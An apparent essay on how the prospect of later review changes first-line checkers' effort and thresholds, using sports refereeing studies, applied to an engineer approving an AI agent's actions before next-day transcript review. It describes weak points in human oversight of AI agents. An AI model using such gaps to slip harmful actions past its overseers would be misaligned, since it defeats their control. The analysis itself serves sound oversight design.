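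Loafing could explain that disappointing record, but so could priming. Human Reliability distinguishes independent checks, in which two people verify the information separately, from primed checks, in which one tells the other what to expect. A nurse who hears "ten milligrams, correct?" may see ten milligrams however carefully she looks. There is also not enough evidence to conclude that double-checking fails, or to tell whether the first nurse, who is in the live overseer's position, prepares the dose less carefully because a colleague will check it.

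All of these laboratory studies may understate loafing because, as Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* points out, participants know they are being watched. The article also quotes Cymek's view that researchers need to test skilled workers who do such work routinely. But the studies could also overstate loafing, since a student with nothing to lose if a simulated chemical plant overheats may stop checking sooner than an engineer whose customers could lose their accounts.

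### Referees whose decisions can be corrected

Football is a useful comparison because referees are skilled, their decisions have real stakes, and they decide before a video official can prompt a correction. *The Effects of Real-Time Feedback on Effort and Performance* (Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, 2024) used professional refereeing as a natural quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers studied a change without assigning anyone to a group. It examined referees' effort, the quality of their first decisions, and the quality of the final decisions after feedback.

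The effects of video review depended on the referees' experience. The study found some evidence that experienced referees put in less effort under video review, but their first decisions did not get worse, and their final decisions improved because they could now correct their mistakes. Inexperienced referees put in more effort but made worse first decisions. Video review corrected just enough of the additional errors to make their final decisions as good as before.

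Neither group clearly relaxed in the sense used here, which requires both less attention and worse judgement. The experienced referees put in less effort without getting worse, perhaps because they had been making more effort than their decisions needed. The inexperienced referees got worse even though they were trying harder. Neither result matches a simple version of the argument for relaxing, which predicts less effort and worse first decisions together.

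It is unclear why more effort would go with worse decisions. One possibility comes from research on social facilitation, the finding that people do better on simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. A new referee's judgements are not yet well practised, so knowing that someone is checking every important call might distract him more than it helps. Another possibility is deferral, in which he tried hard to see what happened but made a provisional call because he expected help. He may also have changed how much evidence he wanted before blowing the whistle. A count of wrong first decisions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

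The decline among inexperienced referees must have been substantial if review was correcting many of their errors. Suppose, for illustration, that video review corrects a third of wrong first decisions. Wrong first decisions would then have to rise by half, say from 10 to 15, for the final number of errors to stay at 10. If review corrected only a tenth of errors, a rise of about 11% would be enough.

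These findings warrant caution. A 2022 conference version stated without qualification that experienced referees reduced their effort, while the published abstract reports only "some evidence" of this. Experience was also not randomly assigned. Because leagues drop weaker referees, experienced referees may differ from newcomers in talent as well as practice.

The conference version also reports that the effects changed as referees gained experience with video review. How referees behave in their first months under review may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave later, and the same could be true of engineers who have just learned that someone reads their session transcripts.

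The biggest difference between football and transcript review is how quickly people learn of their mistakes. A referee hears about a mistake during the match, while he still remembers what he saw, and can change the decision himself. He also regularly learns which of his judgements are unreliable. The retailer's engineer may hear the next day that she approved a bad deletion, or never hear at all. Rapid correction may be part of what allowed experienced referees to save effort safely.

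### When saving effort is efficient

An employer might reply that a second check is meant to let people relax. If the morning reviewer can easily find and repair an error, the engineer wastes effort by exhausting herself to prevent it the night before. The experienced referees are the best example, because they put in less effort, yet their first decisions were just as good and their final ones were better.

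The saving is limited by how much damage the review repairs. The attentive engineer stops 84% of harmful actions. If q is 0.18, the review repairs 18% of the damage from the actions she misses. Her own rate can then fall to about 80% before more damage goes unrepaired than when she worked without review. If it falls to 73%, the rate of the less attentive engineer in the earlier example, unrepaired damage ends up about 38% higher than before the company added the review. If the review covers hardly any transcripts, she can relax very little.

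Even this calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the harmful actions she misses as he is at catching harmful actions in general. He may be better, since he can search the whole transcript and compare the old query result with the deletion command, or worse, if the actions she overlooks look harmless to everyone. The mix of harmful actions she misses also changes as she relaxes, because she starts to let through obvious ones that she would once have stopped. To find out how many he catches, an organisation would need to plant harmful actions and see which ones get past both people.

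For checking less to be reasonable, the engineer must also put the effort she saves to good use. In the chemical-plant experiment, participants who checked the automation less had more time to order chemicals and change coolant. The researchers recorded how well they did both, but the paper doesn't include those results. If the other work improved, part of what looks like loafing was a reasonable division of labour. An employer might welcome an engineer checking less if she uses the time to test the agent's next batch on a copy of the database, but not if she watches television. She may still benefit just as much from watching television, because she avoids tedious reading and it is the customers who lose their accounts if she misses a mistake.

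Finally, the reviewer has to keep up his own effort. He reads the transcript after the engineer has already approved each action, which puts him in the same position as Cymek and Manzey's participants, who checked less and less as they learned that the first inspector rarely made a mistake. If the engineer relaxes because he will read the transcript, and he skims it because she was watching, each is relying on a careful check that the other is no longer doing.

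## Leaving the decision to the later reviewer

Two people can each examine a doubtful case properly and still leave it undecided, because each expects the other to settle it. Cricket officials have done something like this, and it is unusually well documented because television cameras filmed what they let pass.

### No-balls between wickets

In cricket, a bowler must land with some part of the front foot behind a line. If the whole foot lands over it, the delivery is a no-ball. The batting side gets a run, and the batter can't be bowled or caught off that ball. An umpire behind the bowler has to judge the foot, then look up at the far end, where a fast ball arrives about half a second later.

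According to *TV umpire set to take over calling of front-foot no-balls* (Collins, 2020), a third umpire, who watches television replays, has commonly checked the bowler's foot since cricket adopted its Decision Review System in 2008. But he checked it only when a wicket fell, meaning the batter was out. If the replay showed a no-ball, the batter stayed in. If the on-field umpire had wrongly called a no-ball, the call stood and the bowling side lost its wicket.

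This happened in Wellington in 2016, when umpire Richard Illingworth called a no-ball just as New Zealand's Doug Bracewell bowled the Australian batter Adam Voges, who had made seven runs. According to The Cricketer's *I just don't think that's right*, replays showed Bracewell's foot well behind the line. Voges went on to make 239. The Independent's *England vs Sri Lanka* describes a similar escape for the English batter Alex Hales.

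The International Cricket Council (ICC), cricket's governing body, told umpires to allow for this asymmetry. Its general manager of cricket, Geoff Allardice, said in *Geoff Allardice praises Ashes umpires, says ICC are not considering changes* that umpires were told to call a no-ball only when they were certain. If they were unsure and a wicket fell, the third umpire could check. This made deferral official policy, but if no wicket fell, a doubtful ball counted as legal and nobody reviewed it.

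Measured in runs, the asymmetry is fairly small. Suppose one ball in 60 takes a wicket and a wicket is worth 30 runs. The bowling side loses one run from a wrong no-ball call plus, on average, half a run for the wicket the call might cancel. The batting side loses only the one run from a missed no-ball, because the third umpire would reprieve a dismissed batter. On those figures, an umpire should call a no-ball whenever he thinks it more than 60% likely, which is well short of certainty. Umpires probably cared about their reputations too. Journalists were still bringing up Illingworth's mistake four years later, while hardly anyone remembers any particular missed no-ball.

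On-field umpires came to miss many no-balls. In a 2018 Test match (the five-day form of the game) in Colombo, Sky Sports found that 40% of the balls Sri Lanka's Lakshan Sandakan bowled before lunch on the third day were no-balls. *Sandakan's repeat no balls hurt Sri Lanka* reports that the on-field umpire called none of them. In Brisbane in 2019, the Australian broadcaster Seven Network counted 21 uncalled no-balls by Pakistan's bowlers in two sessions. One of the 21 dismissed David Warner, so the third umpire checked it and Warner batted on. That check caught the no-ball that would have mattered most, but Australia didn't get the runs it was due for the others. The bowler, 16-year-old Naseem Shah, had overstepped repeatedly before that ball, and with no call to warn him, he didn't correct his run-up in time to avoid losing his first Test wicket.

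A match at Southampton in July 2020 gives a rough idea of how often umpires miss no-balls. Collins reports that the on-field umpires signalled three in five days and that the third umpire found three more when he checked dismissals. A Test has at most 40 wickets, so the third umpire found three no-balls in 43 balls or fewer, while the on-field umpires called three in the rest of the match. Even though three is a small number and bowlers may overstep more often when they strain for a wicket, so large a gap is hard to explain unless the on-field umpires were missing most no-balls.

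### Deferring or looking elsewhere

Deferral may not be the main reason umpires missed no-balls. The Cricketer quotes former Australian captain Ricky Ponting as saying that some of the Brisbane no-balls were four or five inches over the line and concluding that the umpires weren't looking at it. Collins thinks they were watching the batter's end to avoid repeating Illingworth's error. Before the Brisbane match, Allardice had denied that umpires weren't watching the line.

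These explanations predict different mistakes. An umpire who watches the line but leaves close calls to the replay will miss only marginal no-balls, while one who is watching the batter will miss blatant ones too. If Ponting was right about the distances, many of the misses happened because umpires weren't watching the line, which counts as relaxing even if they were putting their attention to good use elsewhere. The television check could have caused either reaction.

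This evidence comes from individual cases, not a controlled study. Broadcasters counted no-balls in matches where the problem had already become obvious, and without a comparable count from before 2008, nobody can tell how many the umpires would have missed anyway. The ICC's instruction is better evidence of deferral than the counts, because under it umpires were supposed to leave doubtful balls to the replay.

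The ICC eventually gave the third umpire the whole task of calling front-foot no-balls. It tried this in 2016 but dropped it because of the cost. *ICC announces no-ball change for T20 World Cup* reports that in further trials, officials called 13 no-balls in 4,717 deliveries. At the Women's T20 World Cup in early 2020, on-field umpires had instructions not to call front-foot no-balls, which freed them to watch the batter. Test cricket first used the system that August.

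Then the equipment failed at the Brisbane Test of December 2021, and the job went back to the on-field umpires. *No-ball tech issues as Warner reprieved* reports that England's Ben Stokes overstepped 14 times in the opening session and that officials called only two. The third umpire called one of those two, on the ball that bowled Warner. Umpires used to leaving the line to someone else may have lost the habit of watching it. The written rule was also vague. Wisden points out that it told the third umpire to review the bowler's foot but not whether to do so on every ball or only when a wicket fell.

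### Football's ban on "no decision"

The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes football's laws, tried to stop referees from leaving decisions to video review. A video assistant referee (VAR) checks footage of goals, penalties, red cards and cases of mistaken identity, and can recommend that the referee reconsider. IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* requires the referee to decide first as if there were no VAR, and doesn't allow "no decision". IFAB's reasons are that allowing "no decision" would lead to indecisive refereeing, too many reviews and serious problems if the technology failed, as happened in cricket in Brisbane.

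The VAR protocol lets assistant referees delay an offside flag, which looks like deferral but still requires them to make a judgement. An assistant who sees an attacker offside normally raises the flag at once, and the referee stops play. But if the attacker is about to score or has a clear run at goal, the assistant may keep the flag down until the attack is over. A wrong flag would end a chance that the VAR cannot restore, whereas the VAR can cancel a goal that should not have counted. If the attack ends in a goal, a penalty or a corner, the assistant must raise the delayed flag, which gives the VAR a decision to review. An assistant who is unsure and never raises the flag, hoping that the VAR will decide, is deferring.

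Referees do not always follow the ban. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) covers 11 referees in Israel's top division over 19 months and draws partly on notes from their sessions with a sport psychologist. Some began making fewer critical decisions on the field because they knew the VAR would correct them if necessary. One complained of colleagues "just waiting for the VAR to make decisions for them". Others stopped play for every minor infringement, so that no goal could follow an infringement the VAR might find.

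The league's own figures fit the complaint only loosely. On-field referees made 81 critical errors in two-thirds of the 2019–20 season, compared with 69, 49 and 52 in the three full seasons before it. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the cameras may have exposed errors that once went unnoticed, or that the referees were still adapting. The referees were also overloaded, often refereeing one match and acting as VAR in another within the same round. Errors had already risen the season before, when the league used VAR in only 30 matches. Review corrected 62 of the 81 errors, leaving 19 uncorrected, fewer than in any of the three earlier seasons.

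Referees also have a personal reason to defer. A 2022 study by Holder and colleagues, cited in *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga* (Böttger and Vischer, 2024), found that VAR protects referees' reputations and makes them less responsible for errors.

### Doubtful cases that nobody decides

Under IFAB's *VARs Experiment Protocol (Summary)*, a VAR is supposed to ask "was the decision clearly wrong?", not whether the referee was right. The first decision stands unless the footage shows a clear and obvious error. Lukas Brud, IFAB's general secretary, applied this to offside in theScore's *Football rules chief*, saying that if officials need several minutes to find an offside, the error isn't clear and they should leave the original decision alone.

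This works well if the referee has actually made a decision, but not if he defers to the VAR. Suppose the referee is unsure about a collision in the penalty area and lets play continue, expecting the VAR to settle it. The VAR also finds the footage unclear, so the referee's decision stands. The outcome is "no penalty", although neither official concluded that there was no foul.

Suppose there are 100 such collisions. In 60, the answer is obvious and the referee gets it right. The other 40 are doubtful, and half of them are fouls. When the referee decides these himself, he is right 70% of the time for both fouls and fair challenges. The footage settles half of the doubtful cases and leaves the rest as unclear as before.

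| The referee | The reviewer | Right at first | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| decides every case | none | 88 | 88 |
| decides every case | reverses only clear errors | 88 | 94 |
| lets all doubtful cases go | reverses only clear errors | 80 | 90 |
| lets all doubtful cases go | decides afresh | 80 | 94 |

In the third row, the referee lets all 40 doubtful cases go, including 20 fouls. The reviewer clearly sees 10 of these fouls and reverses those calls. The footage is unclear in 20 of the 40 cases, including the other 10 fouls, so "no penalty" stands by default. Review now produces only two more correct decisions than the referee would have made alone, instead of six. If the footage settled only a quarter of the doubtful cases, the final number of correct decisions would be 85, which is worse than with no review at all.

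The default also favours one side. The six errors that remain when the referee decides for himself are three missed fouls and three wrong penalties, but all ten that remain when he defers are missed fouls. If an overseer approved every doubtful action by an AI agent, the only remaining errors would likewise be harmful actions that went ahead.

### What accuracy and reversal rates leave out

*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which VARs made 9,732 checks and 795 reviews. Referees' decisions were right 92.1% of the time at first and 98.3% after the VAR intervened. This is good evidence that review corrects errors, but it can't show how the prospect of review changed first decisions, because both figures come from matches with a VAR. In the invented example, review raises accuracy by six points when the referee decides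 and by ten when he defers, so review can improve accuracy more when the referee does worse.

*Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the 92.1% as accuracy before VAR was introduced, so the figure cannot serve as the missing baseline. The paper also notes that Spitz and colleagues left out "grey zone" decisions, where experienced referees disagreed about the right answer. Those are the cases an unsure referee would be most tempted to leave to the VAR.

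Walker and colleagues counted how often English Premier League referees changed their decisions after going to the pitch-side monitor. Referees made 250 such visits in 1,520 matches between 2021 and 2025, five of them for incidents they had not seen. In the other 245, they reversed their decision 233 times, or 95%. But video assistant referees (VARs) send referees to the monitor only when they think there has been a clear error. The figure therefore leaves out doubtful cases, and it could be this high whether referees were deciding carefully or deferring constantly. The rate also depends on how readily VARs intervene. In Israel, where clubs and the media wanted VARs to intervene more, referees changed 55 of 80 decisions at the monitor, or 69%.

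A comparison with a league that has no VAR provides a baseline, but it needs to count referees' first decisions. In *When technology meets judgment*, Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues (2026) compared the Premier League with the division below it and estimated that VAR was associated with about seven extra penalties and seven extra red cards per 100 matches. These figures count final decisions, so they don't separate penalties the referee gave at once from those he gave after a review. Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp measured first decisions, but not whether referees were leaving decisions to the video reviewer.

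Estimates of the value of review can be wrong for the same reason. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), a study of tennis, warns that applying corrections to a fixed set of human decisions overlooks how correction changes those decisions.

### Reviewers who decide afresh

The gap appears only if the reviewer gives weight to the first decision. In the last row of the table, he judges every doubtful case from scratch. He correctly decides the 20 cases that the footage settles and, like the referee, about 70% of the others. Deferral then doesn't reduce accuracy, but the reviewer has to do the referee's work as well as his own.

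Cricket adopted this arrangement in 2020, when the third umpire began judging every ball. ESPNcricinfo reports that the bowler still gets the benefit of the doubt if the pictures are inconclusive. But even then, someone has looked at the ball and applied a known rule.

Baseball's new review system also gives no weight to the umpire's decision. Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's ball or strike call and have cameras settle it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of 8,447 challenges succeeded. The consistency of umpires' calls near the edge of the strike zone largely continued its earlier trend, though it should have fallen if umpires had been leaving difficult pitches to the cameras. The edge of the zone they called also moved closer to the automated one. The league redefined the zone that same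 year, so the new review system may not be the cause.

However, baseball is a weak test of deferral, because an umpire has to call every pitch one way or the other and can't count on a challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails. Players left many wrong calls unchallenged, and even a reviewer who decides afresh can't correct an error if nobody asks for a review.

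Football's reviewers may also defer to referees less than the rules require. Hiru News reports that UEFA, European football's governing body, wants VARs to stop lengthy reviews and step in only when a decision is blatantly wrong. If VARs have been deciding close calls afresh, fewer cases go undecided than IFAB's standard implies. Enforcing that standard would then leave more cases undecided, unless referees also stopped deferring to VARs.

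### How strict a reviewer should be

There is a good argument for some deference. Mungan (2025), in *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards*, models a VAR who thinks the referee's decision is right with probability π. A wrong final decision costs C, and interrupting the game costs K. If the VAR alerts the referee, the referee keeps his decision anyway with probability p(π). The VAR should alert him when

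(1 − p(π)) × (1 − 2π) × C ≥ K.

The term 1 − 2π is the chance of correcting an error minus the chance of creating one. If interruptions do no harm, the VAR should step in whenever an error is more likely than not, but he should be more certain if they do some harm. For example, if the referee always follows his advice and an interruption does 40% as much harm as a wrong decision, the VAR should step in only when he is at least 70% sure of an error. If a wrong decision would do twice as much harm, perhaps because the other team has scored since the incident, 60% is enough.

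A reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning interrupts nobody, so K is much smaller, although investigating a case and restoring data still take work. He therefore has less reason than a VAR to require a clear error before overturning a decision. Mungan's football model also assumes that leaving a wrong decision in place is as bad as overturning a right one. If leaving a harmful deletion in place is worse than restoring accounts that nobody needed, the reviewer should restore the accounts even when he thinks the approval was probably right.

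Mungan takes the referee's first decisions as given, but their meaning changes if the referee is deferring to the VAR. Suppose the footage alone suggests a 60% chance of a foul, and a referee who is right about 70% of such cases lets play continue. If that was his honest judgement, the chance of a foul falls to 39%, and the VAR should leave the decision alone. If he was only waiting for the VAR, the chance is still 60%. The VAR therefore needs to know whether the referee made a judgement. In the Premier League he can partly find out, because the referee explains what he saw and the VAR compares this with the footage, according to the league's *VAR* page. A referee who hasn't made up his mind will have little to explain.

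In the retailer's case, the transcript shows that the engineer approved the deletion of 12,400 accounts. The reviewer may take this as her considered judgement and assume that she knew about the 900 recent orders and had a reason to go ahead. But if she approved the deletion because he would be reading the transcript in the morning, he should give her approval no weight. Unless she wrote down her reasons, he can't tell from the log why she approved it.

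## How officials change their standard when calls can be overturned

An official who knows his calls may be overturned can keep watching closely and deciding every case himself, but start to require more evidence for one kind of call than he used to. The best evidence of this comes from tennis, where cameras recorded the accuracy of line calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them.

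### Line calls in tennis

Up to ten officials work on a professional tennis match, and most of them judge whether the ball lands in or out on a single line. From March 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge these calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then decided the call, and a large screen showed the result to the crowd. Players had two or three challenges per set, lost a challenge only when it failed, and rarely ran out. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) traces the introduction of challenges partly to a 2004 US Open match that Serena Williams lost after a series of disputed calls.

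Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye for television before they allowed challenges, so Almog and colleagues could compare 109 men's singles matches without challenges with 589 that had them. Once challenges began, a correct call in the Hawk-Eye data might have been the umpire's own or the result of a successful challenge. The researchers combined the data with records of challenges to recover the original calls, and checked their work against video of 43 matches. They treated each crew as one decision-maker because they couldn't tell which official had made a call.

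The main analysis uses 16,812 bounces within 100 millimetres of a line. Before players could challenge calls, officials got 13.9% of these wrong. Afterwards the rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, a fall of 8%, but this is not statistically significant after controlling for factors such as the ball's speed and distance from the line. Mistakes fell by 17% in rallies, while the overall rate on serves did not change.

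The kind of mistake officials made changed more clearly. For balls within 20 millimetres of a line, they called "in" 42.8% of the time before challenges were introduced and 49% afterwards, although the share that landed in stayed the same. They made 34% more mistakes on balls that landed just out, and fewer on balls that landed just in.

Almog and colleagues explain this by what happens after each kind of mistake. If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" and the player challenges successfully, the player wins the point, as he would have with a correct call. A wrong "out" stops a rally that can't be resumed from the same position. The umpire then has to decide whether the other player could have returned the ball, and either replays the point or awards it to the challenger, which may infuriate somebody either way. An unsure official can avoid that decision by calling the ball "in".

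An official who helped introduce Hawk-Eye told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The tour also didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during these years, so fear of a poor assessment probably doesn't explain the change.

### A changed standard, not lost attention

Calling a ball "out" stops play, much as refusing a request stops an agent. The published percentages imply that before challenges were introduced, officials stopped play for about three-quarters of the balls that landed just out and about 40% of those that landed just in. With challenges, they stopped play for about two-thirds and 36%. Both rates fell, as they do when an observer requires stronger evidence before intervening. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.92 before and 0.78 after, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size because the earlier matches contained only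 556 such close balls.

Almog and colleagues also plotted how often officials called "in" against the ball's distance from the line. The curves for the two periods had similar slopes in the middle, so officials distinguished "in" from "out" on close balls about as well as before.

Mistakes on balls between 20 and 100 millimetres from a line are a better test of attention, because an attentive official should seldom make them. Once players could challenge calls, these mistakes became about a fifth less common on serves and a quarter less common in rallies. If officials had relaxed because Hawk-Eye would correct them, they should have made more of these mistakes. They seem to have paid slightly more attention while also changing their standard.

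Mistakes on serves within 20 millimetres of a line rose by 23%, because the changed standard caused more mistakes than extra attention prevented. Kellogg Insight suggests that officials were already watching serves as closely as they could, since they know roughly when and where a serve will land. They have more room to improve during rallies.

The shift took more than a year to develop fully, so a study of the first few months would have largely missed it. It was concentrated in the early rounds, where tournaments use less skilled officials. Almog and colleagues found no significant shift from the quarter-finals on. The shift did not differ in the same way between bigger and smaller tournaments, which suggests that skill mattered more than the stakes. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect this. A change in the relative seriousness of the two errors moves the best threshold less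 when d′ is higher, so an official who sees well has less reason to adjust.

The study has no good comparison group of tournaments that continued without challenges, so something else that changed between 2005 and 2008 may have contributed. Clay-court tournaments did continue without them, but the ball leaves a mark on clay, so an official could already call a doubtful ball "in" and let the receiving player ask for a check of the mark. Almog and colleagues left these tournaments out partly because their officials had this incentive long before Hawk-Eye.

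### What an overturned call costs the umpire

To estimate how much officials minded each mistake, Almog and colleagues used their model of an umpire who chooses both his effort and his threshold. A correct call is worth 1 to him, and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. If players challenge that kind of mistake with probability η, it is worth on average

η × (1 + c),

where c measures how much he dislikes an overturn. If c is 0, he only wants the right decision to stand in the end, and a corrected mistake is as good as a correct call. If c is −1, his embarrassment exactly cancels his relief at the correction. If c is below −1, he would rather his mistake had stood.

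The researchers estimated the cost of attention from matches without challenges, then found the values of c that would explain the calls in matches with challenges. These were −1.37 for a wrong "out" and −0.90 for a wrong "in". An overturned "out" call was therefore worth −0.37 to the umpire, compared with 0 for the same mistake before challenges. The gap between a correct call and this mistake grew from 1 to 1.37, so the paper concludes that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls.

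The 37% applies only to the roughly 45% of wrong "out" calls that players challenged. Averaged over all wrong "out" calls, the loss grew by about 17%. The average loss from a wrong "in" fell by about 4%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Together, these changes made a wrong "out" about 22% worse relative to a wrong "in". The threshold rule for an ideal observer, applied to the calls within 20 millimetres, gives almost the same figure. This suggests that a modest change in losses can produce a visible shift, though it isn't independent confirmation because the calls come from the same matches.

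By these estimates, officials changed their calls mostly to avoid a wrong "out", which a challenge would expose but not properly repair, rather than because they had relaxed about mistakes Hawk-Eye would fix. They minded a wrong "in" only slightly less than before, because the embarrassment of being overturned offset almost all the relief of knowing the call would be corrected.

Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions in tennis are "way better" than they were before challenges, so these findings don't mean that challenges made the sport less fair.

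### Baseball's smaller strike zone

A baseball umpire makes a similar choice on every pitch the batter lets pass. If the pitch passes through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, it is a strike, which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a "ball", which counts in his favour. An umpire who requires more evidence before calling a strike therefore calls strikes in a smaller area.

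FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared the opening weeks of 2026, the first season with player challenges, with the same weeks of 2025. It defined the called zone as the area in which a pitch is more likely than not to be called a strike. For a batter six feet tall, this zone shrank from about 454 square inches to 439. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 8 to 22 square inches. Overturned calls hardly affected the result, as the zone had shrunk very slightly more when FanGraphs restored the umpires' original calls.

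Some pitchers think umpires are now leaving it to players to challenge close pitches. Zac Gallen of the Arizona Diamondbacks told the Arizona Daily Star (2026) that umpires seemed to be leaning toward "ball" on the theory that "if they want to challenge it, they can challenge it". His teammate Merrill Kelly had the same impression.

However, the league also redefined the strike zone that season, which could also explain the change. The old zone was three-dimensional, and its top and bottom depended on the batter's stance. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), the new one is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league expected this to shrink the zone somewhat, from 449 to 443 square inches in one common situation. Umpires had also begun to call more balls before players could challenge their calls. FanGraphs' *Your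 Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that in 2025, after the league tightened its standards for grading umpires, their accuracy rose on pitches outside the zone and fell by 1.7 percentage points on pitches inside it.

Lee and colleagues tried to separate these influences with 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They measured every pitch against one fixed zone, adjusted for changes in the official definition, and projected the trend of the previous eleven seasons into 2026. For each edge of the zone, they estimated where umpires switch from "ball" to "strike" and how sharply. The switch point moved further inward than projected at the bottom and on both sides, but not at the top. The sharpness stayed on trend, so umpires seem to have changed their threshold for calling a strike but not their ability to tell balls from strikes.

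Umpires called strikes on pitches just outside the zone 33% to 51% less often than their 2015–2025 average, depending on the type of pitch, but they did not become consistently better at recognising pitches inside it. Some of the earlier calls counted as errors may have been correct under the old definition, though, because they were judged against the fixed zone the league adopted in 2026.

The adjustment can't fully separate the effects of the new definition from those of the new challenges, since both began for every umpire on the same day. A straight line fitted to eleven seasons would also underestimate a trend that sped up in 2025.

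FanGraphs found that the bottom of the zone had moved down, while Lee and colleagues found that it had moved up. A change in measurement may explain the disagreement. The league recorded a pitch's height at the front of the plate until 2025 and at the middle in 2026. The middle is 8.5 inches further on, so the ball has dropped by the time it gets there. Lee and colleagues corrected for the drop, while FanGraphs describes no such correction. Without one, both the top and the bottom of the zone would look lower in 2026 even if umpires had not changed. The zone's area would stay about the same, so the finding that it shrank probably still holds.

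Challenges may push umpires toward "ball" because a wrong "ball" is more likely to be corrected than a wrong "strike". The cameras can correct either mistake before the next pitch, but only if a player challenges the call. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side challenged 31% to 65% of the time and the batting side only 19% to 30%. Over the full season, catchers also won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

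Umpires who are unsure should then lean toward "ball" if they mainly want the right result, but toward "strike" if they mainly fear being overturned in public. They leaned toward "ball", which suggests they mainly wanted the right result, but the new definition and the existing trend would also have pushed them that way.

A wrong call may also stand because no player challenges it. In June 2026 an umpire called a ball on a pitch from Gallen to Tampa Bay's Junior Caminero that had just clipped the zone. A challenge would have ended Caminero's turn at bat. The catcher, Gabriel Moreno, didn't challenge because he had shifted position late and wasn't sure of the call, and his team had asked players to save their challenges early in games unless they were certain. Caminero then hit a three-run home run off Gallen.

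A single overturned call seems to have affected umpires only briefly. They moved the relevant edge of their strike zone in the right direction for the rest of that game, most clearly after wrongly calling a ball. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change by the start of the umpires' next game, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

### Leg-before decisions in cricket

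In cricket, a batter is out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits his leg or pad when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him. The umpire has to judge where the ball would have gone, and by custom he gave the batter the benefit of the doubt. This made sense while his decision was final, because a wrong "out" ended the batter's innings, whereas the bowler could try again after a wrong "not out". The Decision Review System now lets either side challenge a decision, so a batter can get a wrong dismissal reversed. That should make umpires more willing to give batters out.

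There is some evidence that cricket umpires have changed their standard for spinners, who bowl slowly and make the ball turn. Bal writes in *The arrival of the DRS* that review has encouraged umpires to give more leg-before decisions, and that such dismissals by spinners rose from 1.69 per five-day Test in the decade before review to 2.56 in a later five-year period. But ESPNcricinfo's *Are umpires giving more lbws now than they did before the DRS?* (2020) concludes that fast bowlers have much less reason than spinners to think umpires have changed. Batters' new ability to reverse a wrong "out" is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, because it should have benefited fast bowlers too.

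The change may also have started too early for the review system to have caused it. Good Areas' *The new creature called LBW* dates it to the early 2000s, before the system existed, when television graphics began to show viewers where the ball had travelled in relation to the stumps. Umpires may have learned that more balls would have hit the stumps than they used to believe, and so given more batters out without requiring less evidence. Counts of dismissals, like football's penalty counts, also include decisions that the review changed.

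Reversal rates don't settle the question either. Chicago Booth Review's *How well do umpires make decisions?* (2015) describes a study by Ram Shivakumar of 1,201 challenges in 126 matches. Among challenged leg-before decisions, "out" calls were between 75% and 182% more likely to be reversed than "not out" calls. This could mean that umpires had become too eager to dismiss batters, but it could equally mean that bowlers challenge more speculatively than batters, or that the rules protect "not out" calls. *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* (Muthu, 2021) explains that review overturns a "not out" only if the tracking system predicts that more than half the ball would have hit the target area around the stumps.

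### Drifting toward the error that review can repair

These cases suggest that when review can correct one kind of error better than the other, officials drift toward making that kind. Tennis is the clearest example. Cricket's front-foot no-balls and football's delayed offside flags also fit, but there the governing bodies told officials to lean that way. Those instructions show that the governing bodies accept the reasoning, but they are weak evidence that officials drift without being told. Leg-before decisions and the strike zone fit only loosely, and both have other good explanations.

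The rule can also fail. David Almog, the tennis study's lead author, gave Kellogg Insight the hypothetical example of a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm can overrule the judge if it rates a defendant as too dangerous. Under the rule, the judge should release more people, because the algorithm would correct wrong releases. Almog expects that the judge might instead release fewer, to avoid being overruled. His reasoning is sound if the judge cares more about his own record than about the outcome.

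Tennis can't show which motive is stronger, because both pushed officials away from wrong "out" calls, which were harder to repair and more embarrassing. The motives conflict only when the error that review repairs is also the embarrassing one. The model's estimates suggest that an official in that position might hardly change his standard, since tennis officials' relief and embarrassment over a wrong "in" nearly cancelled out. Relief should count for more where the overturn is private or the official has no reputation to protect.

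The rule also gives an official no reason to change his standard when review repairs both errors equally well. The threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from one error to the harm from the other, which stays the same if both fall by the same proportion. But paying attention then prevents less harm, so he may become less attentive without changing his standard.

### Stopping an agent or letting it run

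When someone oversees an AI agent, the type of action determines which errors can be repaired. If the retailer's engineer wrongly refuses a payment to a supplier, the reviewer can have the agent make it in the morning, and the supplier waits a few hours. If she wrongly approves a payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone. She is therefore likely to start refusing more payments. If a backup can reverse a deletion, she is likely to start approving more deletions. She could become stricter about payments and more lenient about deletions on the same night, and an employer who looked only at her overall refusal rate might see no change.

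The size of the drift can be large. With the figures from the earlier worked example, and an engineer who always uses the best threshold, the possibilities are:

| What later review repairs | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84% | 16% |
| 80% of the loss from wrong approvals | 58% | 4% |
| 80% of the loss from wrong refusals | 97% | 43% |
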